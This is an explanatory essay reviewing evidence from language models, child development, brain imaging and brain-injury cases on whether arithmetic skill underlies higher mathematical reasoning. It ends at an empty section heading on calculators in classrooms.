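# Whether machines need arithmetic in order to reason, and what narrow skills show about general capability

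## What the claim means and how a language model does a sum

Arithmetic is adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and such networks are the core of today's general AI systems. They can help with advanced mathematics and still get sums wrong, which most people would not expect, since children learn arithmetic before algebra. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nine months earlier, in *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had set seven AI systems 10,000 additions each. Except for one that could run code, the systems made more mistakes as the numbers got longer, and most were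 already making mistakes at twenty digits.

Those seven systems date from 2025 or before, and the best of their successors are far better at sums, but the puzzle remains. Bie and colleagues write that in people the two skills are "clearly related and strongly ordered", with arithmetic the more basic. If machines can master the more advanced skill while their arithmetic is still unreliable, then perhaps that skill never depended on arithmetic, or perhaps the sums were a poor measure of what the machines could do.

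Much of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Here, arithmetic competence means giving correct answers for a stated range of numbers under stated conditions. The term "foundation" is harder to define.

### Four meanings of "foundation"

The claim that arithmetic is a foundation may be about learning. It would then mean that a person or machine that never learned arithmetic could not learn harder reasoning. Testolin (2024) leans this way in *Can Neural Networks Do Arithmetic?*, a survey of the field, suggesting that models may need better elementary skills to "bootstrap more reliable mathematical abilities". A learner that gained the harder skill without the easier one would clearly refute the claim. For language models, that would mean training two copies, one on ordinary text and one on text without worked sums, and finding that both reason equally well. A model that reasons well but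 adds badly would be weaker evidence, because it might have learned enough arithmetic early on to support its reasoning and later lost some of that arithmetic.

Arithmetic could instead be something a system has to use while it solves a problem. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that models need number skills of their own for complex technical work, and they call calculators and long written calculations "crutches". To refute this, a researcher would have to disable the arithmetic in a finished system, remove any calculator, and show that the system still reasoned as well as before. The result would hold only for the kind of problem tested, because calculating the load on a bridge requires multiplication, while a proof about infinite sets may not.

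A weaker claim is that arithmetic scores predict reasoning scores. Testolin points to research on children in which basic numeracy, such as counting and comparing quantities, strongly predicts later achievement in mathematics. Refuting the weaker claim would take a large set of people or models in which the two scores were not correlated, because a correlation allows for individual exceptions. Even a strong correlation would not show that either skill depends on the other. For example, taller schoolchildren read better than shorter ones, mostly because they are older.

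Another reading of the claim is that a sum is a sample of reasoning itself. A long addition and a hard proof would then draw on one underlying skill, say following a procedure accurately over many steps, and the addition would show that skill in a form that is easy to mark. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) treat arithmetic this way in *Close enough?* when they recommend it for studying how models handle precise information in general. The claim fails if sums and proofs go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose most wrong sums came from the way software splits long numbers, and changing the format fixed the sums but not the proofs. The two scores might still correlate across models, for instance because larger models did better at both, but the sum would not be a sample of whatever the proof requires.

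The claim that harder reasoning requires arithmetic is different from the claim that arithmetic guarantees such reasoning. A pocket calculator disproves the second claim, since it multiplies without error but doesn't reason, though it has no bearing on whether arithmetic is necessary. Anyone who argues that arithmetic is necessary also has to say how much is needed, because a system that gets a 300-digit addition wrong may still be able to do all the arithmetic that any proof requires.

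### Long multiplication by columns

We can multiply 47 by 86 one column at a time, starting from the right. In the units column, 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column has two products, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 6 = 24, which add up to 84 with the carried 4, so we write 4 and carry 8. In the hundreds column, 4 × 8 = 32, and adding the carried 8 gives 40. The answer is 4042. The usual school layout uses the same four single-digit products but groups them by row, adding 282 (47 × 6) to 3760 (47 × 80).

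Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the rule for numbers of any length. Count the digits of each number from the right, starting at zero, and call them $x_0, x_1, \dots$ and $y_0, y_1, \dots$, with zeros beyond the leading digit. Then for column $k$

$$T_k = q_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} x_i \, y_{k-i}, \qquad q_k = \lfloor T_k / 10 \rfloor, \qquad d_k = T_k - 10\,q_k$$

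Here $T_k$ is the sum of the column's products and the carry from the column to its right, $q_k$ is the carry to the column on its left, and $d_k$ is the digit to write down. The units column has no incoming carry. In the tens column above, the products add up to 80 and the incoming carry is 4, so $T_1$ is 84, the outgoing carry is 8 and the digit is 4.

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two $n$-digit numbers need $n^2$ single-digit products. Two-digit numbers need 4, four-digit numbers 16, and twenty-digit numbers 400, while adding two twenty-digit numbers takes only twenty column sums. Multiplication also produces bigger carries. When a person adds two numbers, the carry is never more than 1, but in 99 × 99, an example from Bolton and colleagues, the tens column comes to 170, which carries 17 to the next column.

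Each step stays easy because it involves only two digits and a carry. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) bases its argument on this point. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) listed all 1,553 steps that long multiplication can require in one particular layout. Calculating 74,829 × 6,153 takes 56 steps. Long products are hard because many small steps must be done in order without missing any. Changing the last digit of one factor can also change every digit of the answer. For example, 47 × 86 is 4042, but 47 × 85 is 3995.

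### What the model receives and what it can do with it

A language model gets 47 × 86 as text. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer versions of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but leaves 567 whole. To add the two numbers, the model has to match the 4, which is a separate token, with the 7 at the end of 567. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no digits were left over.

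The model runs once from input to output for each token it writes. This run, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a fixed number of operations one after another, however hard the question is. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, uses the same 24 layers for each token whether the question is 2 + 2 or a twenty-digit product.

How much of a sum a model must compute in one pass depends on its tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) give the example of 347 + 231 in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. A model with three-digit tokens must produce 578 in a single pass, while a model with one-digit tokens produces 5, then 7, then 8 over three passes and can leave the later digits until it gets to them. They trained small networks from scratch on three-digit additions, varying the tokens of the question and the answer separately. Networks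 that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably. Those that had to write it all at once did not learn reliably, though their best runs were close to perfect when the question was split into single digits.

In that experiment, the networks wrote the units digit first, which suits addition because each carry is worked out before the digit that depends on it. In ordinary text, the leading digit comes first. A model that answers 47 × 86 directly has to write the 4 of 4042 first, even though changing a units digit in the question can change that 4 to a 3.

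A neural network runs on multiplication and addition, but it still has to learn arithmetic. In a forward pass, even a small model multiplies its internal signals by stored weights and adds up the results hundreds of millions of times. The numbers 47 and 86 enter the network as tokens, just as words do, and it gives the right answer only if training has arranged the weights so that the right tokens come out. Mohsenvand tested Qwen3.5-0.8B on 2,446 single steps of column arithmetic, each shown as a small picture of three cells. Before any training on these steps, the model got 12 right, all of which only required copying one digit. The odd format must explain part of that failure, but even with eight solved examples in the prompt, the model got at most 158 out of 2,380 right. It got all 2,446 right only after training on the steps themselves.

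A model can get around the fixed depth of a forward pass by writing down intermediate results, called written steps or chain of thought. Bai and colleagues show how this works for 12 × 34. The model writes 48, then 360, then their sum, 408. Each result becomes part of the input to later passes, so the computation can spread over as many passes as the model has room to write. Reasoning models, which learn to produce long written steps before they answer, use this heavily. Kreitner and colleagues measured 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation.

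When a language model uses a calculator or a code tool, the multiplication happens outside the network. The model writes 47 * 86 as a line of code, an ordinary computer runs it, and 4042 comes back as text. The model still has to call the tool when it needs it, pass on the right numbers and copy out the result. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code sometimes failed to call the tool and sometimes miscopied the result.

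### Why "can it multiply?" has several answers

If a model must answer immediately, the test measures what its weights can compute or recall in a few passes. If it can write out steps, the test measures whether it can carry a procedure through to the end, and if it has a tool, mostly whether it calls the tool when it should and uses it correctly. The results differ accordingly. Bolton and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens for the answer, and Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right. Mohsenvand allowed about 32,000 tokens for three leading models of October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three got all 120 products right, up to twenty digits by twenty, and made mistakes only on additions of 300 and 1,000 digits.

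Those models are very different, so written steps cannot explain the whole gap in their results. Written steps also don't help every model. In the same comparison, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of 220 problems without written steps and 3 with them, because on the other 217 it kept writing until it reached the length limit.

Testers do not always know whether a model has used a calculator. Kreitner and colleagues told the commercial models not to use one, but could not see what happened on the companies' servers, so they treat those scores as an upper limit. Studies also mark answers differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept any answer within half a percent of the true one, so for 47 × 86 anything from 4022 to 4062 would pass. Bolton and colleagues require every digit to be correct. A model that gets the approximate size right but some digits wrong could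 therefore score well in the first study and badly in the second.

### The positions in dispute

Two of the four positions concern what reasoning depends on. Some researchers think a system must be able to work exactly with numbers before it can learn harder reasoning, or before it can be trusted to do it. Others think arithmetic and reasoning are separable, so a system can be good at one and bad at the other.

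The other two views are about measurement, and a person can hold either one along with either view about dependence. Probe tasks are simple problems with a known procedure and adjustable difficulty, such as long sums and puzzles. Their defenders think these tasks show a system's general ability to reason more clearly than harder, messier tests do. Critics think a narrow test measures mainly the narrow skill, and that neither success nor failure on it is much evidence of what else the system can do.

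## The case that arithmetic comes first

The usual argument for putting arithmetic first starts from the small capacity of working memory, which Ribner (2026) describes as the ability to keep several pieces of information in mind at a time. Suppose a child has to work out how much lawn remains when a garden of 12 metres by 9 gets a patio of 6 metres by 8. A child who knows that 6 × 8 is 48 subtracts it from the garden's 108 square metres and gets 60. A child who doesn't know it has to count up in eights, keeping track of the running total and the number of eights, while remembering the 108 and what it was for. That child is likely to lose track of something, quite possibly the plan for solving the problem.

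Algebra seems to fill this store. Ünal, Forsberg and colleagues, in *The Role of Domain-General Attention and Domain-Specific Processing in Working Memory*, ran five experiments in which people had to remember verbal or spatial items while doing a second task, such as evaluating an expression or mentally rotating a shape. If the second task uses the same store, people forget more of the items. Only the algebraic tasks made verbal memory worse. Someone solving an algebra problem probably has little verbal memory to spare for working out 6 × 8.

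### Arithmetic fluency in children

The fullest recent version of the argument is *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency*, a 2025 review by Nicole McNeil, Nancy Jordan, Alexandria Viegut and Daniel Ansari. They describe a fluent child as one who recalls that 6 × 8 = 48 without effort and can use relations between numbers, for instance by treating 9 + 5 as 10 + 5 minus 1. According to *Science Explains How Children Best Learn Math*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, fluent students are better equipped to learn algebra, reason with fractions and solve word problems. Other research links fluency to later education and income.

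McNeil and colleagues argue that facts and understanding build on each other. In their account, a child first combines numbers without being able to explain how, then learns to put the method into words ("start with the bigger number"), and then practises until it takes almost no thought. Discussion then deepens what the child knows, and the cycle repeats. They defend short timed drills, but only on facts a child already gets right, because time pressure moves children from counting to recall.

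Some understanding also has to come before the facts. Schwartz (2026), in *4 Research-Backed Tips for Mastering Math Facts*, lists the early milestones in the review: knowing that the last number counted gives the size of the set, comparing written numbers, and adding 3 to 7 by counting on from 7. On this view, the facts and ideas that come before algebra develop together, and the times table is only part of them. This is more plausible than the claim that drill comes first, but it is harder to test, because a good score on a page of sums could come from knowing the facts or from understanding the ideas.

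In a commentary on the review, developmental psychologist Melissa Libertus finds it persuasive but points to a gap in the memory argument. Libertus notes in the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *The Smart Way to Teach Math*, that a calculator would also free the child's attention. Libertus thinks people underrate a different benefit. A child who knows the facts well can notice that 9 is 4 + 4 + 1 and also 5 + 5 − 1, and can learn how numbers relate from such patterns.

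A child who gets the answer to 6 × 8 quickly, whether from memory or a calculator, has more attention for the rest of the problem. But a calculator gives the child little reason to ask how 6 × 8 relates to 5 × 8, and noticing such patterns matters for learning. If Libertus is right, a child who always used a calculator could solve today's problem and still be badly prepared for algebra.

### What early maths predicts

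If later maths builds on arithmetic, children who start ahead in arithmetic should tend to stay ahead. Duncan, Dowsett and colleagues (2007), in *School Readiness and Later Achievement*, checked this in six surveys that followed children for years, four from the United States and one each from Britain and Canada. The surveys measured maths, reading, attention and behaviour at about age five or six, and then maths and reading again at ages between about eight and fourteen. In simplified form, the team fitted this equation to each survey:

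$$A = a + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 T + \beta_4 B + \gamma C + e$$

Here $A$ is a child's later achievement, and $M$, $R$, $T$ and $B$ are the child's maths, reading, attention and behaviour at school entry. $C$ is the child's background, such as family income, the mother's education and, in most of the surveys, ability test scores from before school. $a$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part of later achievement that the other terms don't explain. All scores are in standard deviations, so $\beta_1$ is the expected difference in later achievement between two children whose early maths scores are one standard deviation apart but who have the same $R$, $T$, $B$ and $C$.

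The coefficient on early maths, $\beta_1$, averaged 0.33, compared with 0.13 for reading and 0.07 for attention, and behaviour hardly mattered. So a child who entered school ahead of 84% of classmates in maths, and average in everything else, would later be ahead of about 63% of them. Before controlling for the other variables, early maths and early reading correlated about equally with later achievement, at 0.47 and 0.44. In *School readiness and later achievement*, Romano, Babchishin and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,521 Canadian children and again found that maths was the strongest predictor.

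The figure of 0.33 depends heavily on the largest of the six surveys, which covered about 10,800 American children. It gave the highest coefficient for early maths on later maths, 0.53, and was the only one that didn't test children's ability before they started school. When Duncan and colleagues gave every coefficient equal weight, the average for maths fell to 0.20.

Early maths also predicted later reading (0.26) about as well as early reading did (0.24). Learning to count doesn't obviously teach a child to read, so the early maths tests probably measured something wider, such as general ability. Duncan and colleagues raise this possibility and accept that their maths figure may overstate the causal effect.

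The evidence from older children is more specific to mathematics. *Early Predictors of High School Mathematics Achievement* (2012), by a team led by the psychologist Robert Siegler, used two national surveys. One tested 599 American children at ages 10 to 12 and again five years later, and the other tested 3,677 British children at 10 and at 16. Knowledge of fractions and division at the first test predicted algebra and overall maths at the second. According to *Carnegie Mellon-Led Research Team Finds Knowledge Of Fractions and Long Division Predicts* (2012), the university's announcement of the study, the controls included IQ, working memory, reading comprehension, parents' education and income, and skill at adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers.

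Tes' *Fractions and division predict maths success* reports that, after controls, ten-year-olds' skill with fractions and long division did not predict most later literacy skills. Siegler's team used this result to answer the possible objection that these are simply the hardest items on a maths test at that age, and so pick out the brightest children. If that were the explanation, the same items should have predicted literacy as well. The result makes a link within mathematics more credible than the early-childhood data do. However, the link is with fractions and division, while most tests of language models use whole-number addition and multiplication.

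Whole-number addition might be necessary for algebra even if skill at it predicted nothing. If every child in a class can add, that ability cannot predict which of them will do well at algebra, however much algebra depends on it. Siegler's team explains its own result in a related way, saying that many students never master fractions and division, so differences in those skills can be predictive.

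### Why prediction is not enough

All these studies compare children who differ in many ways, and statistical controls remove only the differences a survey measured, and only as well as it measured them. Recalling number facts is supposed to help by freeing working memory. But a child with more working memory will probably learn number facts faster and also find algebra easier, so the two skills would rise together even if neither helped the other. Siegler's team controlled for working memory, but no short test captures it fully, and whatever the test misses can still make arithmetic look more important than it is. A good school or a patient parent can have the same effect if the child has them at both ages.

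Studies of adults have the same problem. Xu and colleagues tested 236 undergraduates on simple arithmetic, fractions and algebra, and found that the scores fitted a model with basic number skills at the core and harder mathematics in layers around it. But the students had learned all of these skills years before, so the fit doesn't show which skill made which possible.

An experiment can give better evidence by improving the arithmetic skills of some children, chosen at random, and later testing all the children on something harder. In 2007, Duncan and colleagues called for similar trials of early maths programmes.

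Training improves the practised skill. Schwartz mentions several studies in which timed practice made students faster and more accurate at number facts. In *The Effects of Long-term Abacus Training on Topological Properties*, people with long training in calculating on an imagined abacus scored higher on a maths test than a control group. But maths tests usually contain plenty of calculation, so that gain may be near transfer, an improvement on tasks similar to the practised one. The view that arithmetic is a prerequisite for reasoning needs evidence of something closer to far transfer, an improvement on dissimilar tasks.

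Training in one skill has a poor record of improving distant skills, an effect known as far transfer. Gilbert and Kim (2026) review the evidence in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*. One meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that training in executive function (skills such as planning and self-control) produced large gains on similar tasks but no significant gains on distant ones. Two others found that music lessons had no significant effect on wider mental skills after accounting for study quality. A fourth found far-transfer effects to be "small or null". Some results are positive, such as those for computer programming, but even arithmetic may not carry over between everyday and school maths. Gilbert and Kim also cite evidence that correlations often overstate causal effects.

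Their own data include a success, but it ran from reading to maths, the opposite of the direction the prerequisite view would suggest. In a trial with 2,870 pupils, researchers randomly assigned 30 schools in one American district to a reading programme built on science and social studies, either for three years or for only the last of those years. Fourteen months after the programme ended, pupils who had received all three years did better on the state maths test than those who had received one. Their reading scores accounted for about half of the gain. The state test consists mostly of word problems, and its published questions include no bare sums, so a stronger reader could score higher without being any better at addition. This is also a problem for the long-term surveys, which treat a maths score as a measure of mathematics.

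Poor transfer does not refute the prerequisite view. If algebra requires arithmetic only up to some level, extra practice will help only the children below that level, and a trial that averages over all children may find very little effect. Duncan and colleagues looked for this pattern by fitting separate slopes to the weakest third of children and the rest. Early maths seemed to matter more for the weakest third in the largest survey, but they report no such pattern in the other two surveys they checked. A fairer test would take children whose arithmetic is poor, bring a random half up to standard, and see whether that half then learned algebra more easily.

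### Simple numbers in the mathematician's brain

Brain scans offer a different kind of evidence. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with the same level of education. Participants heard 72 statements from advanced mathematics, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant," and 18 about history and nature. They had four seconds after each one to judge it true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements correctly. The humanities specialists judged 37% correctly, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The two groups did about equally well on the statements about history and nature.

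When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, a network of parietal, temporal and frontal regions became active on both sides of the brain. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated this network, while history and nature activated different areas. In both groups, the parietal and temporal parts of the network also responded when people solved subtractions such as 7 − 2 or just looked at numerals.

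Amalric and Dehaene ruled out several simpler explanations. Some of the mathematical statements referred indirectly to numbers, but excluding those changed almost nothing. The overlap also appeared within individual brains, so it was not a product of averaging across people. Difficulty doesn't explain it either, since the easiest mathematical statements activated the network more than the hardest nonmathematical ones did.

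It is less clear that the network is specific to number. The same regions are active in many kinds of effortful problem-solving, so subtraction and topology might both use general-purpose machinery. Amalric and Dehaene reply that equally difficult statements about history and nature did not activate the network. This is some evidence against the general-purpose explanation, although a statement about debtors in ancient Greece may require memory more than reasoning. They also think advanced mathematics is more likely to combine ideas of number, order, space and logic than to rest solely or mainly on number.

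Even a perfect overlap would not show which skill came first. Daniel Ansari, who later co-wrote the fluency review, made this point in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* Learning arithmetic may prepare people for advanced mathematics, or becoming an expert may change how they do arithmetic, and a scan of adults who can already do both is consistent with either explanation. Ansari suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and watching how their brains changed. Brain injury provides another test, and some patients who lost the ability to do arithmetic could still do algebra.

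### Number handling in language models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the boldest form of the claim about machines in *Number Cookbook*, writing that the ability to understand and process numbers "serves as a foundation for most reasoning tasks". To test that ability, they took 17 tasks from Chinese primary and secondary school curricula and paired them with four ways of writing numbers: whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. They dropped pairings that made no sense or were too complex, which left 41. Besides the four operations, the test covers picking the larger of two numbers, rounding, converting between formats and finding a particular digit in a long number. The numbers had up to 20 digits on the harder tasks and up to 100 on the easier ones, and the models had to answer at once, without tools or written steps.

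Models from 2024 did badly on much of this. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, added whole numbers almost perfectly in the shortest length range but got only about 15% right in the longest. With fractions and scientific notation, average accuracy fell below 20% even for numbers of one to four digits. GPT-4o correctly identified a given digit of a very long number about 20% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

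Lack of practice explains part of this. After Yang and colleagues briefly trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the tasks, it matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them, including adding decimals. It improved little at picking out digits. These gains were on the number tasks themselves, so we can't tell from them whether the model's wider reasoning improved.

Current systems are much better at sums, at least when they can write out their steps, as Mohsenvand's tests showed. Scores on the Number Cookbook test are harder to compare across years. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* used the test in January 2026, but only on numbers of up to seven digits, the range its networks had trained on.

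Models still struggled with numbers in practical tasks later in 2026. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests models that operate phone apps, and on tasks that depended on counting or comparing numbers, the best accuracies were only around 52%. GPT-5.5 led on calculation and Claude Opus 4.7 on counting, and both now have stronger successors. A manual audit of 1,287 steps found only one error in reading the screen, which implies that nearly all the failures came from reasoning. They were not all failures of arithmetic, however, and a model can fail a task with many steps even if it does every calculation correctly.

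Yang and colleagues' claim is about more than arithmetic. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 has misjudged which number is larger, but it has not made a mistake in calculation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, classes comparison as a matter of how a model represents numbers and multiplication as a matter of carrying out a procedure. Most reasoning about quantities probably requires some sense of which is larger, but it is much less obvious that it requires four-digit multiplication.

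### A wrong sum in a right argument

The best argument for multiplication and the other operations is that solutions depend on their results. Yang and colleagues use a problem from a popular test of school maths, in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total number of clips sold. The solver has to work out that it should halve and then add, and also has to get 24 and 72. A solver that follows this plan but writes 48 + 24 = 62 gets the problem wrong. In a longer derivation, every step that relies on a wrong line is also wrong, or right only by luck, and more calculations make at least one error more likely.

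Yang and colleagues add that most mathematics tests understate the danger. Examiners want to know whether a student can choose the right theorem or set up the right equation, so they pick numbers that come out neatly, unlike those in a financial report.

They also respond to the suggestion that the model could simply write out its calculations. They trained a model to follow a written procedure for each task, and it got 67% of remainders right on six-digit divisions, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 1%. But following the procedure took about 17 times as long per question as answering directly, and fractions with more than three digits did not fit within a limit of 2,000 tokens. A long calculation takes up time and space that the model could have used for the rest of the problem. This matters less now that reasoning models routinely write many thousands of tokens, though those tokens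 still cost money.

The working-part argument seems right for any derivation that contains sums, though many proofs contain none. But it shows only that someone or something has to get the sums right, and a calculator could do that for the machine, as it could for the child. Yang and colleagues leave tools out partly because calling one for every number slows the model down, and partly because they believe a machine with general intelligence must be able to handle numbers unaided. Someone who doesn't share that belief can accept the working-part argument and still deny that the network itself has to multiply.

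The argument also concerns using arithmetic, and offers little evidence about whether a model needs arithmetic in order to learn. Yang and colleagues' own description of the models suggests that it doesn't. They compare the models to a careless student who says "I know how to do it, but I didn't get it right." Such a student has learned the method despite making mistakes in arithmetic.

A defender of the prerequisite view can still say that bad arithmetic slows such learning. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. An attempt with a good plan and one wrong sum then gets no more reward than an attempt with no plan, so a model that often makes arithmetic mistakes gets a worse signal about which plans work. If that is the main way arithmetic matters for learning, a model would need sums reliable enough for training to reward good plans, and a calculator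 could also supply those.

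## The case that arithmetic and higher reasoning come apart

A person can lose basic arithmetic and still be able to do algebra. *Impaired Arithmetic Facts But Intact Conceptual Knowledge* (Hittmair-Delazer, Sailer and Benke, 1995) describes a young, highly educated man who had severe trouble with basic arithmetic after a bone marrow transplant, extensive radiation and chemotherapy. He could not solve 2 + 3, but he handled algebraic expressions normally, understood complex word problems very well, and could apply the principles of arithmetic in various tasks.

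A person who knows the rule about brackets can rewrite a − (b + c) as a − b − c without knowing what 8 − 4 is. The same person could read the problem about Natalia's clips, see that the solution is to halve 48 and add the result to 48, and still be unable to get to 72.

*The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) describes many similar cases. A stroke patient known as DRC did badly at whole-number sums but about as well as healthy people at fractions, decimals and numerical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that each mathematical skill depends on the ones taught before it, since schools teach fractions after whole numbers and most methods for fractions use whole-number sums. Another patient, whose dementia had destroyed much of his knowledge of number facts, was outstanding at number Sudoku. A third, Mr N, could not reliably add 2 and 2, but he could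 tell which of two two-digit numbers was larger and reject wildly wrong answers to sums.

Algebra can also survive the loss of most language. A clinical review by Ardila (1998, updated 2017) mentions a retired professor whose algebra was largely intact after a stroke left him with severe language problems, including trouble with number words.

### What two opposite patients can show

A single patient is weaker evidence than it seems that two abilities are separate, because brain damage may impair only the harder task. If an injured person can still play noughts and crosses but not chess, we wouldn't conclude that the brain has a separate system for chess. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for a man who can do algebra but not 2 + 3, but it is possible, because recalling a number fact means finding one exact item in memory, and brain damage might make that harder than applying a rule.

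Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. If one patient has lost skill A but kept skill B, and another has lost B but kept A, the two cases form a double dissociation. Neither skill can then be just a harder version of the other, and each must need something that the other doesn't.

Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke, two of the researchers in the 1995 study, described such a counterpart in 1997. Their patient still knew some memorised facts, such as parts of the times table, but had lost the concepts behind them. Together the two patients form a double dissociation between number facts and an understanding of arithmetic, not, as people sometimes suggest, between arithmetic and algebra.

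This matters less than it might seem for the claim that algebra requires arithmetic, because one person who can do algebra but not arithmetic is enough to refute it, if the tests were sound. The 1997 patient bears on a different claim, that knowing arithmetic facts guarantees understanding, and the pocket calculator was already a counterexample to that. A double dissociation also does not show that two skills have nothing in common, since each can need something of its own while they share most of their underlying processes.

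### He had learned arithmetic first

The main reply to the 1995 case is that the man learned arithmetic long before he lost it. He may have needed years of sums to learn algebra, but not to use it afterwards. His case is good evidence that an educated adult can use algebra without recalling number facts, but it is very little evidence about whether a child could learn algebra that way.

Evidence about learning has to come from people who are still learning. Dowker gave 80 four-year-olds several number tasks, including counting a row of objects and handing over a requested number of them. Children who understand what counting is for will count out the objects, while others grab a handful. Among the children who counted well, 22% grabbed a handful, while 41% of those who counted badly counted the objects out. So it seems that children can learn to count well either before or after they understand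 what counting is for.

Dowker found the same thing in 291 schoolchildren aged five to nine, who had to calculate sums, estimate answers and use one known sum to work out another. Children who were good at one task tended to be good at the others, but individual children could be much weaker at any one of them than at another. A more extreme case is a university student who had an A in A-level mathematics, the English school-leaving exam, but scored zero on a test of subtraction with borrowing. Her case shows that a person can do well in mathematics without one particular procedure, but she was excellent at the other arithmetic tests, so it doesn't show that arithmetic as a whole is dispensable.

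These results are evidence against a fixed order among the elementary skills, but they don't show that a child could skip most of those skills and still reach algebra. Dowker also accepts that a weakness in one skill can eventually hold back others, partly because the child misses connections between them and partly because children who keep failing decide they are bad at maths.

### Market sums and school sums

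Healthy children can also be good at one kind of arithmetic and poor at another. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Nature, 2025). They compared the Delhi children with 471 pupils at nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

Researchers posed as customers and asked children selling vegetables for awkward quantities. A child might have to price 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, add 16 and 21 to get 37, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, between 95% and 98% of the 201 children got each sale right by the second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the same children school problems. Only 54% could do two-digit subtraction on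 paper, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

The Delhi results allow a comparison with school pupils:

| Task | Working children | School pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at a real or pretend stall, by the second try | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Imagined sales, with paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division without a context | 45% | 59% |
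| Market word problem, without paper | 36% | 1% |

The working children were doing their usual job and thought the researchers were ordinary customers, while the pupils played shop with pen, paper and no time limit. Only 10% of another group of pupils, who had a time limit and no paper, gave the right change.

Banerjee and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The children had not just memorised their prices, because the quantities were unusual and many children could also handle goods they didn't sell. Only one of the 400 working children in the first Delhi sample used a calculator. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference. Encouragement made the working children less stressed but no better at abstract subtraction.

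The two groups used different methods. Many working children broke a hard sum into easy ones, for example by treating 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many pupils wrote 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s, and some used tally marks. Among the working children, school seemed to help only with school maths. Those who still attended did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the market word problem.

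The title's claim that skills "do not transfer" is too strong for some of these results. With paper and unlimited time, the pupils solved 96% of the imagined sales, so they could apply school arithmetic to shopping. They struggled when they had to do several steps quickly or in their heads. Putting the same numbers into a concrete setting had only a modest effect, raising working children's scores from 64% to 72% and lowering pupils' scores from 78% to 73%. Division may also be a poor test of what a stallholder knows, because pricing vegetables mostly takes multiplication, and a child can find the change by counting up from 37 to 200.

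Nobody assigned children at random to a stall or a classroom, and the working children were on average a full grade behind. Still, the study is a serious problem for the idea that a child who learns arithmetic can then use it anywhere. A child can be fast and accurate with one kind of sum and fail at another that looks easier. But the study doesn't show that arithmetic is separate from higher reasoning, since both groups were doing arithmetic. The results could even support the prerequisite view, because Banerjee and colleagues conclude that neither group had the skills needed to study mathematics further.

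### Algebra and arithmetic in the scanner

If someone can do algebra without being able to do arithmetic, the two might use different parts of the brain. In *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) scanned 30 undergraduates while they judged whether two expressions were equal. Some expressions used letters, such as a − (b + c), and others digits, such as 8 − (1 + 3). The two tasks were about equally hard, with 88% and 87% of answers correct.

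Cheng and colleagues conclude that algebra relies on brain areas that process meaning, while arithmetic relies more on areas that process speech sounds and space. Their data support only part of this. A scan compares activity at thousands of points, so researchers set a strict threshold to screen out differences that appear by chance. At that threshold, several areas were more active for arithmetic, but none was more active for algebra until the threshold was made much looser. A separate analysis gave better evidence that algebra relies on the meaning areas, which were more active in people who took longer over the algebra.

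Both tasks also activated a broad set of parietal, frontal and occipital areas. The tasks may share a common core, with arithmetic adding the work of calculating. That would fit these scans, the overlap that Amalric and Dehaene found in mathematicians, and the 1995 patient, who could have lost the ability to calculate and kept the core. But the algebra consisted of 16 problems based on rules from primary school, so the scans provide little evidence about harder algebra. A scan can also show only that an area is active during a task, not that the task would fail without it.

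### Calculators in the classroom

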